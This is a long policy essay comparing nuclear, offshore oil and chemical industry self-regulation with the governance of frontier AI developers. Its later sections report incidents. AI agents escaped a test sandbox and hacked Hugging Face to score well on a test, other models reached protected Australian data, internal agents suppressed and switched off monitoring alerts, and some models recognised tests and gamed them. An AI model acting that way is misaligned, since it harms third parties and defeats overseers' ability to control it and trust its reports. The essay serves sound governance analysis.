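INPO's record comes from one industry, so it can't show which of INPO's features matter. Chemical companies tried to police themselves through Responsible Care, a program they set up after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, and the oil industry tried to do the same through the Center for Offshore Safety, set up after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Each lacked several of INPO's features.

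### The proposal for an "INPO for oil"

In January 2011 the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill urged oil companies to found a safety institute modeled on INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* gives the commission's reasons for thinking the model would work offshore. The companies could afford it, as BP's spending on the spill had shown. They also had a motive, because one company's blowout hurt the rest. According to early reports, insurance premiums rose after the spill by up to 25 percent in shallow water and up to 50 percent for deepwater rigs, including rigs that had nothing to do with Macondo. The commission also thought federal inspectors were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise.

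The government also had more power over oil companies than over utilities. The public owns the oil under federal waters, so the government can write conditions into every lease. Under the commission's recommendations, which the National Academies later compiled, a company taking on a new or transferred lease would have had to join the institute or agree to audits.

The commission also saw differences between the two industries. INPO inspects a limited number of fixed sites, which a small group of utilities runs using a few well-known reactor designs. Drilling rigs move from one kind of rock to another, and their equipment keeps changing. Drilling companies range from global firms to small independents, which makes agreement harder. Executives wanted assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, who then ran the federal offshore agency,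 warned that companies might refuse to let competitors' staff see their technology.

The commission treated these differences as reasons to adapt the model, and some of its answers were good. The Gulf had far more installations than there were nuclear sites, but about the same number of exploratory rigs, so the institute could start with the riskiest wells. The oil industry's fragmentation may not have been permanent either. Nuclear officials recalled that utilities had been isolated from one another before the Three Mile Island accident, and their industry became much more cohesive afterward.

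### A lobby that writes the standards

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which has two roles that conflict. Its committees write technical standards, many of which the Interior Department has adopted as federal regulations. It is also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposes rules that would raise its members' costs. For example, it fought a change to accident reporting that would have helped regulators identify risks.

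An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. This is to be expected from an organization that works by consensus, because its standards must also satisfy companies that would have to spend heavily to meet stricter ones. When the government adopts these standards, their weakness becomes part of federal law.

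The evidence for this is mostly insider testimony, and the commission did not systematically compare API's standards with those of other countries. But the testimony fits what happened at Macondo, where no federal rule covered the cement tests or the negative-pressure test.

The commission wanted independence from lobbying rather than from the industry, since INPO also answers to the companies it inspects. Nuclear utilities lobby through a separate association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, so INPO can criticize a plant without weakening a lobbying position of its own.

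### What the industry built

API created the Center for Offshore Safety soon after the blowout and still ran it in 2022, according to *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022). Winter works for API, so his account is friendly. The Center publishes guidance and yearly safety statistics, and it circulates one-page reports of accidents and near misses for crews to discuss.

The Center's most important power comes from the federal management-system rule, which requires operators to have outside firms audit their safety programs. According to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*, the regulator approved the Center as the only body that may accredit those firms. Five firms held accreditation in 2022. The operator sends the audit report to the regulator, which can require the operator to correct any faults.

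API's position is therefore stronger than it was before the blowout. It wrote the recommended practice the rule is based on, runs the body that accredits the auditors, and lobbies the government that enforces the rule. Unlike INPO, the Center does not send teams of engineers from rival companies to watch a crew at work.

Since 2021 API members with offshore interests have paid nothing extra to join the Center, and other companies pay $5,000 a year. INPO's budget is about $5 million a year per member utility. This comparison exaggerates the difference because API members' general dues also help fund the Center, but membership fees that small could not pay for a corps of expert inspectors.

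The Center's sanctions are weak as well. It can withhold its certificate, which a company earns by passing an audit and fixing the faults, but the law requires the audit and not the certificate. An operator can also leave the Center and keep drilling. HWCG's *COS SEMS Certification* reports that the Center has issued 45 certificates to 24 companies since 2013. HWCG, a spill-containment group, holds one of them.

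Many companies have never joined. Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog, reports that members accounted for 78 percent of offshore activity in 2024, but only two drilling contractors belonged. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member, and neither was Cox, the operator with by far the most violations that year.

The blog also compared the Center's count of deaths with the regulator's. From 2020 through 2024 the regulator recorded 12 work-related deaths and the Center recorded three. At least six of the nine missing deaths happened at companies outside the Center, although those companies did only about a fifth of the work. Four of the six came from a single crash on a platform's helicopter deck, so the figures can't prove that non-members are more dangerous, but the industry's main collection of safety data does leave out many of its worst accidents. The blog still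 credits the Center with improving members' safety programs and spreading good practice.

### Two verdicts from the National Academies

In *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), a National Academies committee counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf, and no association represented all of them on safety. The committee repeated the call for a safety organization with no advocacy role. It suggested making the Center independent of API and requiring every organization working offshore to join.

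The committee was less clear about who would impose that requirement. It expected the industry to resist demands from a regulator, and wanted officials to encourage companies and "coach from the sidelines", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). Coaching is unlikely to persuade a company that has already declined to join. The commission's idea of writing membership into leases would have been more effective.

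In 2023 another National Academies committee concluded that offshore work had become safer since the blowout. But it found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil*. One reason was that the management-system rule binds only operators, while contractors do at least 80 percent of the work. Some companies also stayed out of the national system for reporting near misses.

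The evidence does not support giving the Center much of the credit for the safer operations. The government created a new safety regulator and stricter rules for wells in the same years, and the National Academies noted that most of the trends in the data were still short and that companies' reporting was incomplete. The absence of another Macondo is also weak evidence, because operators in the Gulf lost control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009 without a major spill before the Macondo blowout.

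The industry has not followed the main recommendation. In May 2025, API's *The Center for Offshore Safety* still listed the Center among API's own services. That August the Center's director, Russell Holmes, wrote that its members had logged more than 55 million work hours in 2023, so it remains a large organization.

The government could still make membership compulsory, but it has shown no sign of doing so. The Department of the Interior's July 2026 order merging the federal offshore agencies keeps the audit rule in force and does not mention an industry safety institute. It requires the new agency's director to expand and modernize inspections and report on progress within a year. A document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee questions whether the merger removes the barrier between promoting drilling and regulating it. If it does, the regulator backing the Center will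 be weaker.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's program began in Canada in 1985. The American version followed in October 1989, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such programs, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control or are inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was one of these. The share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

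Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, including a code on process safety. The codes specified what activities a company had to carry out but not what results it had to achieve, so a company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

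King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked, using the reports that American factories must file each year on their toxic chemical releases. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The program included 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants.

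The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how clean it was by the difference between its actual and predicted emissions. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

Members were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier for their size and type of product. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. In the main analysis, members cleaned up significantly more slowly than non-members.

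That last result is less certain than it looks. King and Lenox also compared each company only with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between companies. The effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This estimate rests on little data, because it depends on the companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The safest reading is that the program did not make members improve faster and may have slowed them down.

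King and Lenox blame opportunism. A company could join, benefit from the program's reputation and do little, because outsiders could not tell which members followed the codes. King and Lenox's data give little support to their other suggestion, that dirtier companies have more reason to join. Most members belonged to the association before the program existed, and the researchers found no rush of dirty companies to join afterward or of clean ones to leave. Companies' neglect of the codes after signing them is therefore the better explanation.

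The study also measured routine pollution, not the risk of another accident like Bhopal. King and Lenox left accidents out because they are too rare to reveal much about a single company. A member could have improved its control of explosive processes without changing its yearly emissions, so the study tests only part of what the program was meant to achieve.

### How the chemical industry replied

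By 2002 the association had changed the program. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security program now had third-party verification. These changes partly met the critics' demands. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. The data cover only 1987 to 1996, so they can't show whether the revised program works better.

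In 2011 the National Commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably, presenting it as a precedent for the oil industry. It cited an analysis that attributed the program's success to pressure from leading companies' executives at industry meetings. King and Lenox had tested that idea. If such pressure had been strong in the 1990s, members should have improved faster than other companies, but they did not.

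The program also differs across the 53 countries where it operated by 2011, so a single verdict on it would not mean much. *Voluntary Codes* describes the Canadian, American and Australian versions as relatively rigorous, but in many countries a company can belong to the chemical association without taking part in the program.

### Which conditions each industry met

The three industries suggest six conditions for peer oversight. The entries for chemicals describe the American program as King and Lenox studied it.

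| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Chemicals | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Met | Met | Met | All three industries |
| Regulatory backstop | Met | Partly: audits are compulsory, membership is not | Not met: no agency enforced the codes | Nuclear power in the US and Japan, with support from finance |
| Sanctions | Met | Weak | Expulsion possible but never used | Nuclear power and chemicals |
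| Separation from lobbying | Met | Not met | Not met | Mainly offshore oil |
| Expert inspectors | Met | Partly: hired auditors | Not met: self-assessment | Nuclear power only |
| Comparable designs | Mostly met | Not met | Not met | Nuclear power only |

Shared fate is the only condition that all three industries met. It seems to lead companies to set up a program, but the chemical industry's experience shows that it does not make them carry it out. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes this difficulty to each company's temptation to leave the effort to others, because the whole industry suffers when one company fails.

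Comparing the three industries can't show the relative importance of the other five conditions. Nuclear power met nearly all of them and the oil and chemical industries met few, so any one of the five, or some combination, could explain the difference. The evidence for each condition has to come from what happened within the industries.

Of the conditions for peer oversight, a regulatory backstop has the broadest support. Philadelphia Electric changed its managers only after the NRC had closed Peach Bottom, and Japan's peer body had a weak regulator behind it before Fukushima. The National Commission also cites a voluntary program, begun by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee their mortgage losses, and called it "fundamentally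 flawed".

The evidence for sanctions comes from comparing INPO, which has them, with Responsible Care, which in effect did not. King and Lenox concluded that informed outsiders should apply the penalties, because a trade association has legal and practical reasons to go easy on its members. INPO partly contradicts this, because its grades affect what a utility pays for insurance, and the utilities own the insurer. So an industry can punish its own members, though perhaps only when they would pay for one another's accidents.

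The evidence for separating peer oversight from lobbying comes mainly from API's record. The chemical association also lobbied, but King and Lenox did not test whether that weakened its program. They did note that a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union guarding a fish stock, can protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem. The temptation to do this is stronger where the same staff handle both safety and public relations.

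The evidence that peer oversight needs expert inspectors and comparable designs comes only from nuclear power. The need for expertise is fairly safe to assume, because it is hard to imagine people inspecting a plant usefully without understanding it. The need for comparable designs is more doubtful, because nobody has tried an independent, well-funded institute in an industry with varied equipment. Much of what INPO examines, such as whether a plant corrects its faults and how crews handle an emergency, could be examined on any rig. The Center's auditors already judge very different operators against one management standard, although checking a company's safety program is much easier than judging whether its crew can recognize a leaking well.

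## Compliance and safety culture at frontier AI developers

No industry body inspects frontier AI developers the way INPO inspects reactors, and until 2025 few laws governed how they managed catastrophic risk. They now have to meet several sets of requirements, most of them built around the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer states which model capabilities require which safeguards. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers have since made them compulsory.

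### What developers have to comply with

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The framework must cover the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, and the company must review it every year, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that developers generally have 15 days to tell state regulators about a loss of control that causes harm, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

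New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (WXXI News), makes similar demands. Illinois passed a third law in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, like California's law, requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, it is also the first American law to require yearly audits by an independent third party. However, the duties to have a framework and an audit do not begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

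The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models could cause very large-scale harm, or "systemic risk". A developer can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice or prove compliance in some other way. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code and includes a statement from the chairs that they wrote it with only 5 to 15 companies in mind. Signatories set their own acceptable level of risk in their frameworks. They assess each model against that level before release, and if the risk is too high, they add safeguards and reassess it.

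This is goal-setting regulation, but with a weaker check than British offshore operators face. An operator must submit its safety case months ahead and wait for the regulator to accept it. An AI developer must give the EU's AI Office its report on a model by the day of release, and can send the full version up to 15 business days later if the office agrees.

In September 2026 the leading American developers also signed a White House accord on safety. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding.

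| Regime | Document | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | Framework and a report on each model | Risk acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Outside evaluators, unless the developer justifies doing without them |
| California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | None, beyond following the framework | No independent audit |
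| New York | Much the same as California, plus a registration-style statement | None, beyond following the framework | No independent audit |
| Illinois | Much the same as New York | None, beyond following the framework | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | None | Independent assessment of safety controls, promised but not enforceable |
| A company's own framework | The framework | Whatever safeguards the company chose | Whatever the company arranges |

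The Illinois audit is the strongest check in the American laws, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance program. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company did what its framework promised without asking whether the promise was adequate. British inspectors found independent checkers on North Sea platforms doing the same thing.

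*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants. It concludes that a regime needs a capable lead agency, requirements, verification and enforcement, and that it works less well when any of these is underdeveloped. The paper is about security against theft and sabotage, but the same four elements apply to safety. Frontier AI developers now have many requirements but very little verification.

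### The clause on risk culture

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and lists seven indicators of it. Three concern how managers behave: leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. The other four concern whether people can speak up: staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns; they use the internal reporting channels and managers act on the reports; the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year; and it does not retaliate against those who raise concerns.

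A company could meet some of the code's criteria with paperwork, such as a yearly email about the whistleblower policy. Others are harder to fake, because an inspector could ask for the last ten internal reports and find out what managers did about each. The code also counts responsibility as properly allocated when at least one executive monitors risk and does not also run research or products. BP had no such separation at Texas City, where the same managers answered for costs and safety.

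The survey may be the weakest indicator. Under the code, staff would say whether they themselves are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework. Reactor workers in the 2010 survey seemed to judge their colleagues and managers more accurately than themselves, so a developer would learn more by asking staff, as the Deepwater Horizon reviewers did, whether other people fear reprisals.

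Developers can also reduce the clause to a heading in their frameworks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a sample framework that follows the code's structure, with a section called "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" between those on resources and incident response. Templates like this save effort, but the oil companies' spill plans show the risk of everyone filling in the same one without thinking.

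### A dispute over the meaning of a framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group said OpenAI had promised special safeguards at that risk level to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging research, but had not put them in place.

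OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also admits it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

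Whoever is right, the dispute exposes a flaw in the law. Britain's offshore regulator reads a safety case before accepting and enforcing it, so it can ask about an unclear sentence before anyone relies on it. In California, the company publishes and interprets its own framework, and the ambiguity comes to light after the model is out. A developer with vague commitments is also safer from prosecution than one with precise ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He meant that a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

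### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. The agents were apparently looking for information to help them do well on an internal test.

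The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has tested any of the allegations. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

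The break-in fits three of the four relations between a rule and a failure:

- **No rule.** SB 53 mostly makes companies report harm after the event. In August OpenAI asked California to add a duty to monitor models while they are being trained and tested, which is the stage at which its own had escaped.
- **Paper compliance.** The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor agents in ways its own researchers thought important.
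- **A broken rule.** The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies are part of its published framework, that would also be a breach of SB 53.

The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It could still argue that breaking SB 53 was an unfair practice, but its choice of laws suggests that a law about publishing and following a plan is poorly suited to a case where a company's experiments harmed a third party. The penalties are small by the industry's standards. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, although the court could count many more violations. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models would matter far more.

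California also profits from the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The old Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest, but California's attorney general still sued OpenAI.

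### Anthropic's tests, the Australian portal and the pledge to pause

Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during misconfigured tests. This is the closest AI example of people following a rule in substance and causing harm anyway. The operators at Three Mile Island were also doing what their training required. Frameworks require developers to find out what their models can do, including how well they can hack, but these tests become hazardous when the environment is set up wrongly. A law that calls for more testing without addressing how to contain the model under test could make such accidents more common.

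According to the complaint, OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, including a portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told Australia only after a delay. The new AI laws require developers to report to regulators, not to victims, and the deadlines usually start when the developer learns of the incident. Under the EU code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cyberattack after it learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report. The EU could not begin enforcing these rules until August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), after both the Australian access and the attack on Hugging Face.

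Anthropic's change to its framework does not fit neatly into any of the four relations. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. No law required the pledge, and SB 53 allows a developer to revise its framework. The change resembles the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA, except that Anthropic published its revision for critics to read. That is better than quietly breaking the pledge, but it does not restore the safeguard.

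### What OpenAI did without a legal duty

OpenAI has also taken steps that no law required. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Reuters carried in September. It published technical reports on the Hugging Face attack, and on September 16 it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

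OpenAI has also changed its technical safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its models in most uses, and in every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. In nuclear safety terms, it added a second barrier after the first one failed.

In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal models and systems: METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this supports its commitments under the White House accord, so a nonbinding promise has had some effect. But Apollo will see only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can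 withhold material for security or commercial reasons, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

How much these acts reveal about OpenAI's culture depends on when they happened. Most came after a public disaster, when state attorneys general were demanding answers and, from October, OpenAI was under a subpoena from California. BP also spent heavily and accepted outside reviewers after Texas City. The shelved release is better evidence, because the company gave up a product over a test result before the public was hurt. But a manager acting out of fear rather than caution would have made the same decision that month.

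OpenAI's request for stricter rules can also be read in two ways. It had lobbied against SB 53, and in August 2025 it wrote to California's governor asking the state to avoid duplicating the EU code, which it had just said it would sign (OpenAI (2025)). A year later it wanted the state to require monitoring during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would cost smaller rivals more and could become a "moat" around OpenAI. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the rules it requested would fill a real gap.

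### Refusal tests and injury rates

Refusal rates could mislead AI developers as injury rates misled BP's managers. To measure them, staff send a chatbot harmful requests and count how many it declines. These tests cost little to run and produce a percentage that can improve with each new model. They mostly concern frequent harms to individuals. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice.

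A refusal score would have given no information about the July break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its public safeguards while experimenting on models, so the public chatbot could refuse every harmful request while the unprotected version escaped from a test. Injury rates similarly gave no information about the liquid level in BP's distillation tower.

The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse. A chatbot's refusal to help someone make a biological weapon is one of the barriers against that disaster, whereas a hard hat was never a barrier against an explosion. A refusal score therefore measures something relevant to catastrophic misuse but nothing about catastrophes that do not involve misuse.

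OpenAI seems aware of the problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarizes an article the company published on December 3 about measuring whether models behave as intended. OpenAI wrote that repeated tests cover only known risks, and that models can recognize a test and adjust their answers to score well. It now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for misbehavior. It adds that the agents' results depend on their methods and resources, and do not measure how often a problem occurs in practice. Some models heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so tests can understate a model's safety as well as overstate it.

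Even a good containment test would leave a lot of room for accidents. Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times in a sealed environment and it never tries to get out. If the true rate were 3 attempts per 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent, so the test rules out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. If the developer then runs agents 100,000 times in training, as many as 300 attempts would be consistent with the test result. This assumes the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work.

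Two kinds of evidence would show whether fixed tests have the same role that injury rates had at BP. One is how managers use the scores, for instance whether bonuses, board reports or release decisions depend on them while nothing depends on losses of control. The other is whether scores improve as losses of control become more frequent, just as Texas City's injury rate fell while its leaks rose by half. Like those leaks, the 80 episodes that OpenAI reported to California are common enough to track, but the report gives neither the number of test runs nor a figure for any earlier year. Regulators who want to know whether testing has become safer should ask for both.

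### Evidence about culture inside the companies

The best evidence is OpenAI's admission that its monitoring fell short of what its own researchers considered important. This means some staff knew what was needed, as a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had before Three Mile Island.

The rest of the evidence is less certain. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and of having a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A plaintiff writes a complaint to win a case, so these accusations need checking. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. Their warning is more about the technology than about how managers treat dissent. It shows that some staff felt able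 to say such things publicly, though some of them had already left the company.

In October 2025 the attorney general's office agreed not to oppose OpenAI's change of corporate structure after the company promised, among other things, to prioritize safety (MLex (2025)). Such a promise is as hard to enforce as a rule that requires a safety culture. Thirteen months later the same office was suing over specific acts.

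The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers on safety. The best grade in its July 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic. The graders worked mainly from published documents and companies' own answers, so a company can raise its grade by writing more and better documents. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watch crews at work. The four groups going into OpenAI will see more than the graders did, but they have agreed to study models, tests and monitoring systems, not whether the company listens to an engineer who wants to stop a training run.

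In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Catastrophic Liability* that models used only inside a company could run with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. They compared this with Japan before Fukushima, where, according to research they cite, officials followed formally correct procedures while practicing "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They wanted documentation rules that would build a real safety culture. Such rules can make a company record that an alert failed, but whether anyone stops work because of it still depends on the people who read the record.

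Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI has had the worst known incident, a lawsuit and the most outside scrutiny, so more is known about its failings. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems got into places they should not have, but neither has faced a comparable public investigation. Most of what is known about culture on oil rigs has the same limitation, because it comes from close investigation of one company after an accident. The evidence supports the view that OpenAI's safety practices in mid-2026 were poor and that its staff knew of some of the gaps, but it does not show that its culture was worse than its competitors'.

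## Where the analogy between major-hazard industries and frontier AI holds and fails

Several researchers want AI developers to copy the way the nuclear industry polices itself. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and conclude that voluntary programs can be important in making frontier AI safer. Because they chose two industries in which such programs had been key to better safety, their cases can show how a program succeeds but not how often programs fail. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, for example, did little.

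The argument for copying INPO has five premises:

1. Frontier AI carries rare but very large risks.
2. Developers share a fate, so each has a reason to care how the others behave.
3. People know what good practice is well enough to inspect for it.
4. Peers can inspect a developer without taking its secrets.
5. A government regulator stands behind the inspectors.

If all five are true, the argument goes, then a body like INPO and a safety culture at each company would cut the risk.

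*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ greatly, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study INPO, but copying it would require a closer match between the two industries.

### Rare and very large risks

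In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer compares AI with other dangerous work. The institute wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. According to the engineer, a well-run American oil company does not routinely accept any single hazard with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing one person. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

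These figures measure different things, as the engineer partly admits. The survey covers a whole field over many years and records opinions about machines that do not exist yet, while refinery engineers have years of records and detailed models of how their equipment fails. The premise requires only that an AI accident could be very large and that such accidents are rare enough for a clean record to prove little, so it does not depend on the 5 percent figure. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would meet both conditions.

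Disagreement about the risk matters more for safety culture. Hatz lists it among the main differences between the nuclear field and AI, since the bombing of Hiroshima created a shared view of nuclear danger and nothing has done the same for AI. Reactor operators all agree that a melted core is a disaster. At an AI company, one engineer may fear human extinction while a colleague worries mainly about offensive chatbots, so they will not stop work over the same warning signs.

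AI can also do harm at more stages than a reactor can. A reactor is dangerous once it has fuel in it, and the NRC licenses it before then. A model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as at Hugging Face, or when staff use it internally. After release, customers can misuse it, whereas a nuclear plant's customers can't cause a meltdown with the electricity they buy. An inspection just before release would therefore miss much of the danger. This slightly favors the INPO model, because INPO's inspectors look at how a plant runs from day to day.

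### Whether developers share a fate

A disaster at one AI company would probably bring new restrictions on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for utilities. But AI developers also have reasons to welcome a rival's troubles, because they compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. In 1979 most utilities had no competitors in the territories where they sold electricity, so a company with a good reactor lost no customers by helping a company with a bad one. California sued OpenAI, but not its rivals, over the Hugging Face break-in, and a customer who left OpenAI over the incident could have switched to one of those rivals.

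Companies that compete can still cooperate on safety. Independent producers that sell power on open markets bought about half of America's reactors, and safety at those reactors improved. But electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, and a producer doesn't win customers by keeping its pump maintenance secret. AI developers compete on what their models can do, so a company that finishes its safety tests a few months later than a rival may lose business.

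The race also creates a form of the winner's curse, in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). Suppose the chance that skipping a long test will lead to a catastrophe is 2 percent, and five developers estimate it at 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 4 percent. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer that guessed 0.5 percent is the most likely to skip the test and release first. The others then have to choose between skipping the test too and falling behind.

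An AI accident may also hurt outsiders more than the people who caused it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable models, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. Reactor operators and rig crews work next to the hazard, which gives them a personal reason to speak up. OpenAI's staff were in no physical danger when their agents broke into another company's systems. An accident large enough to threaten the staff too would be so severe that nobody could count on learning from it.

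So AI developers share only some of the consequences of each other's accidents. A public backlash would hurt them all, but nothing requires them to help pay for another developer's accident, the way the Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to.

### Whether anyone knows what to inspect for

Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued for years that AI safety researchers are wrong to reject the best practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documents setting out how a system should behave and how much error to accept.

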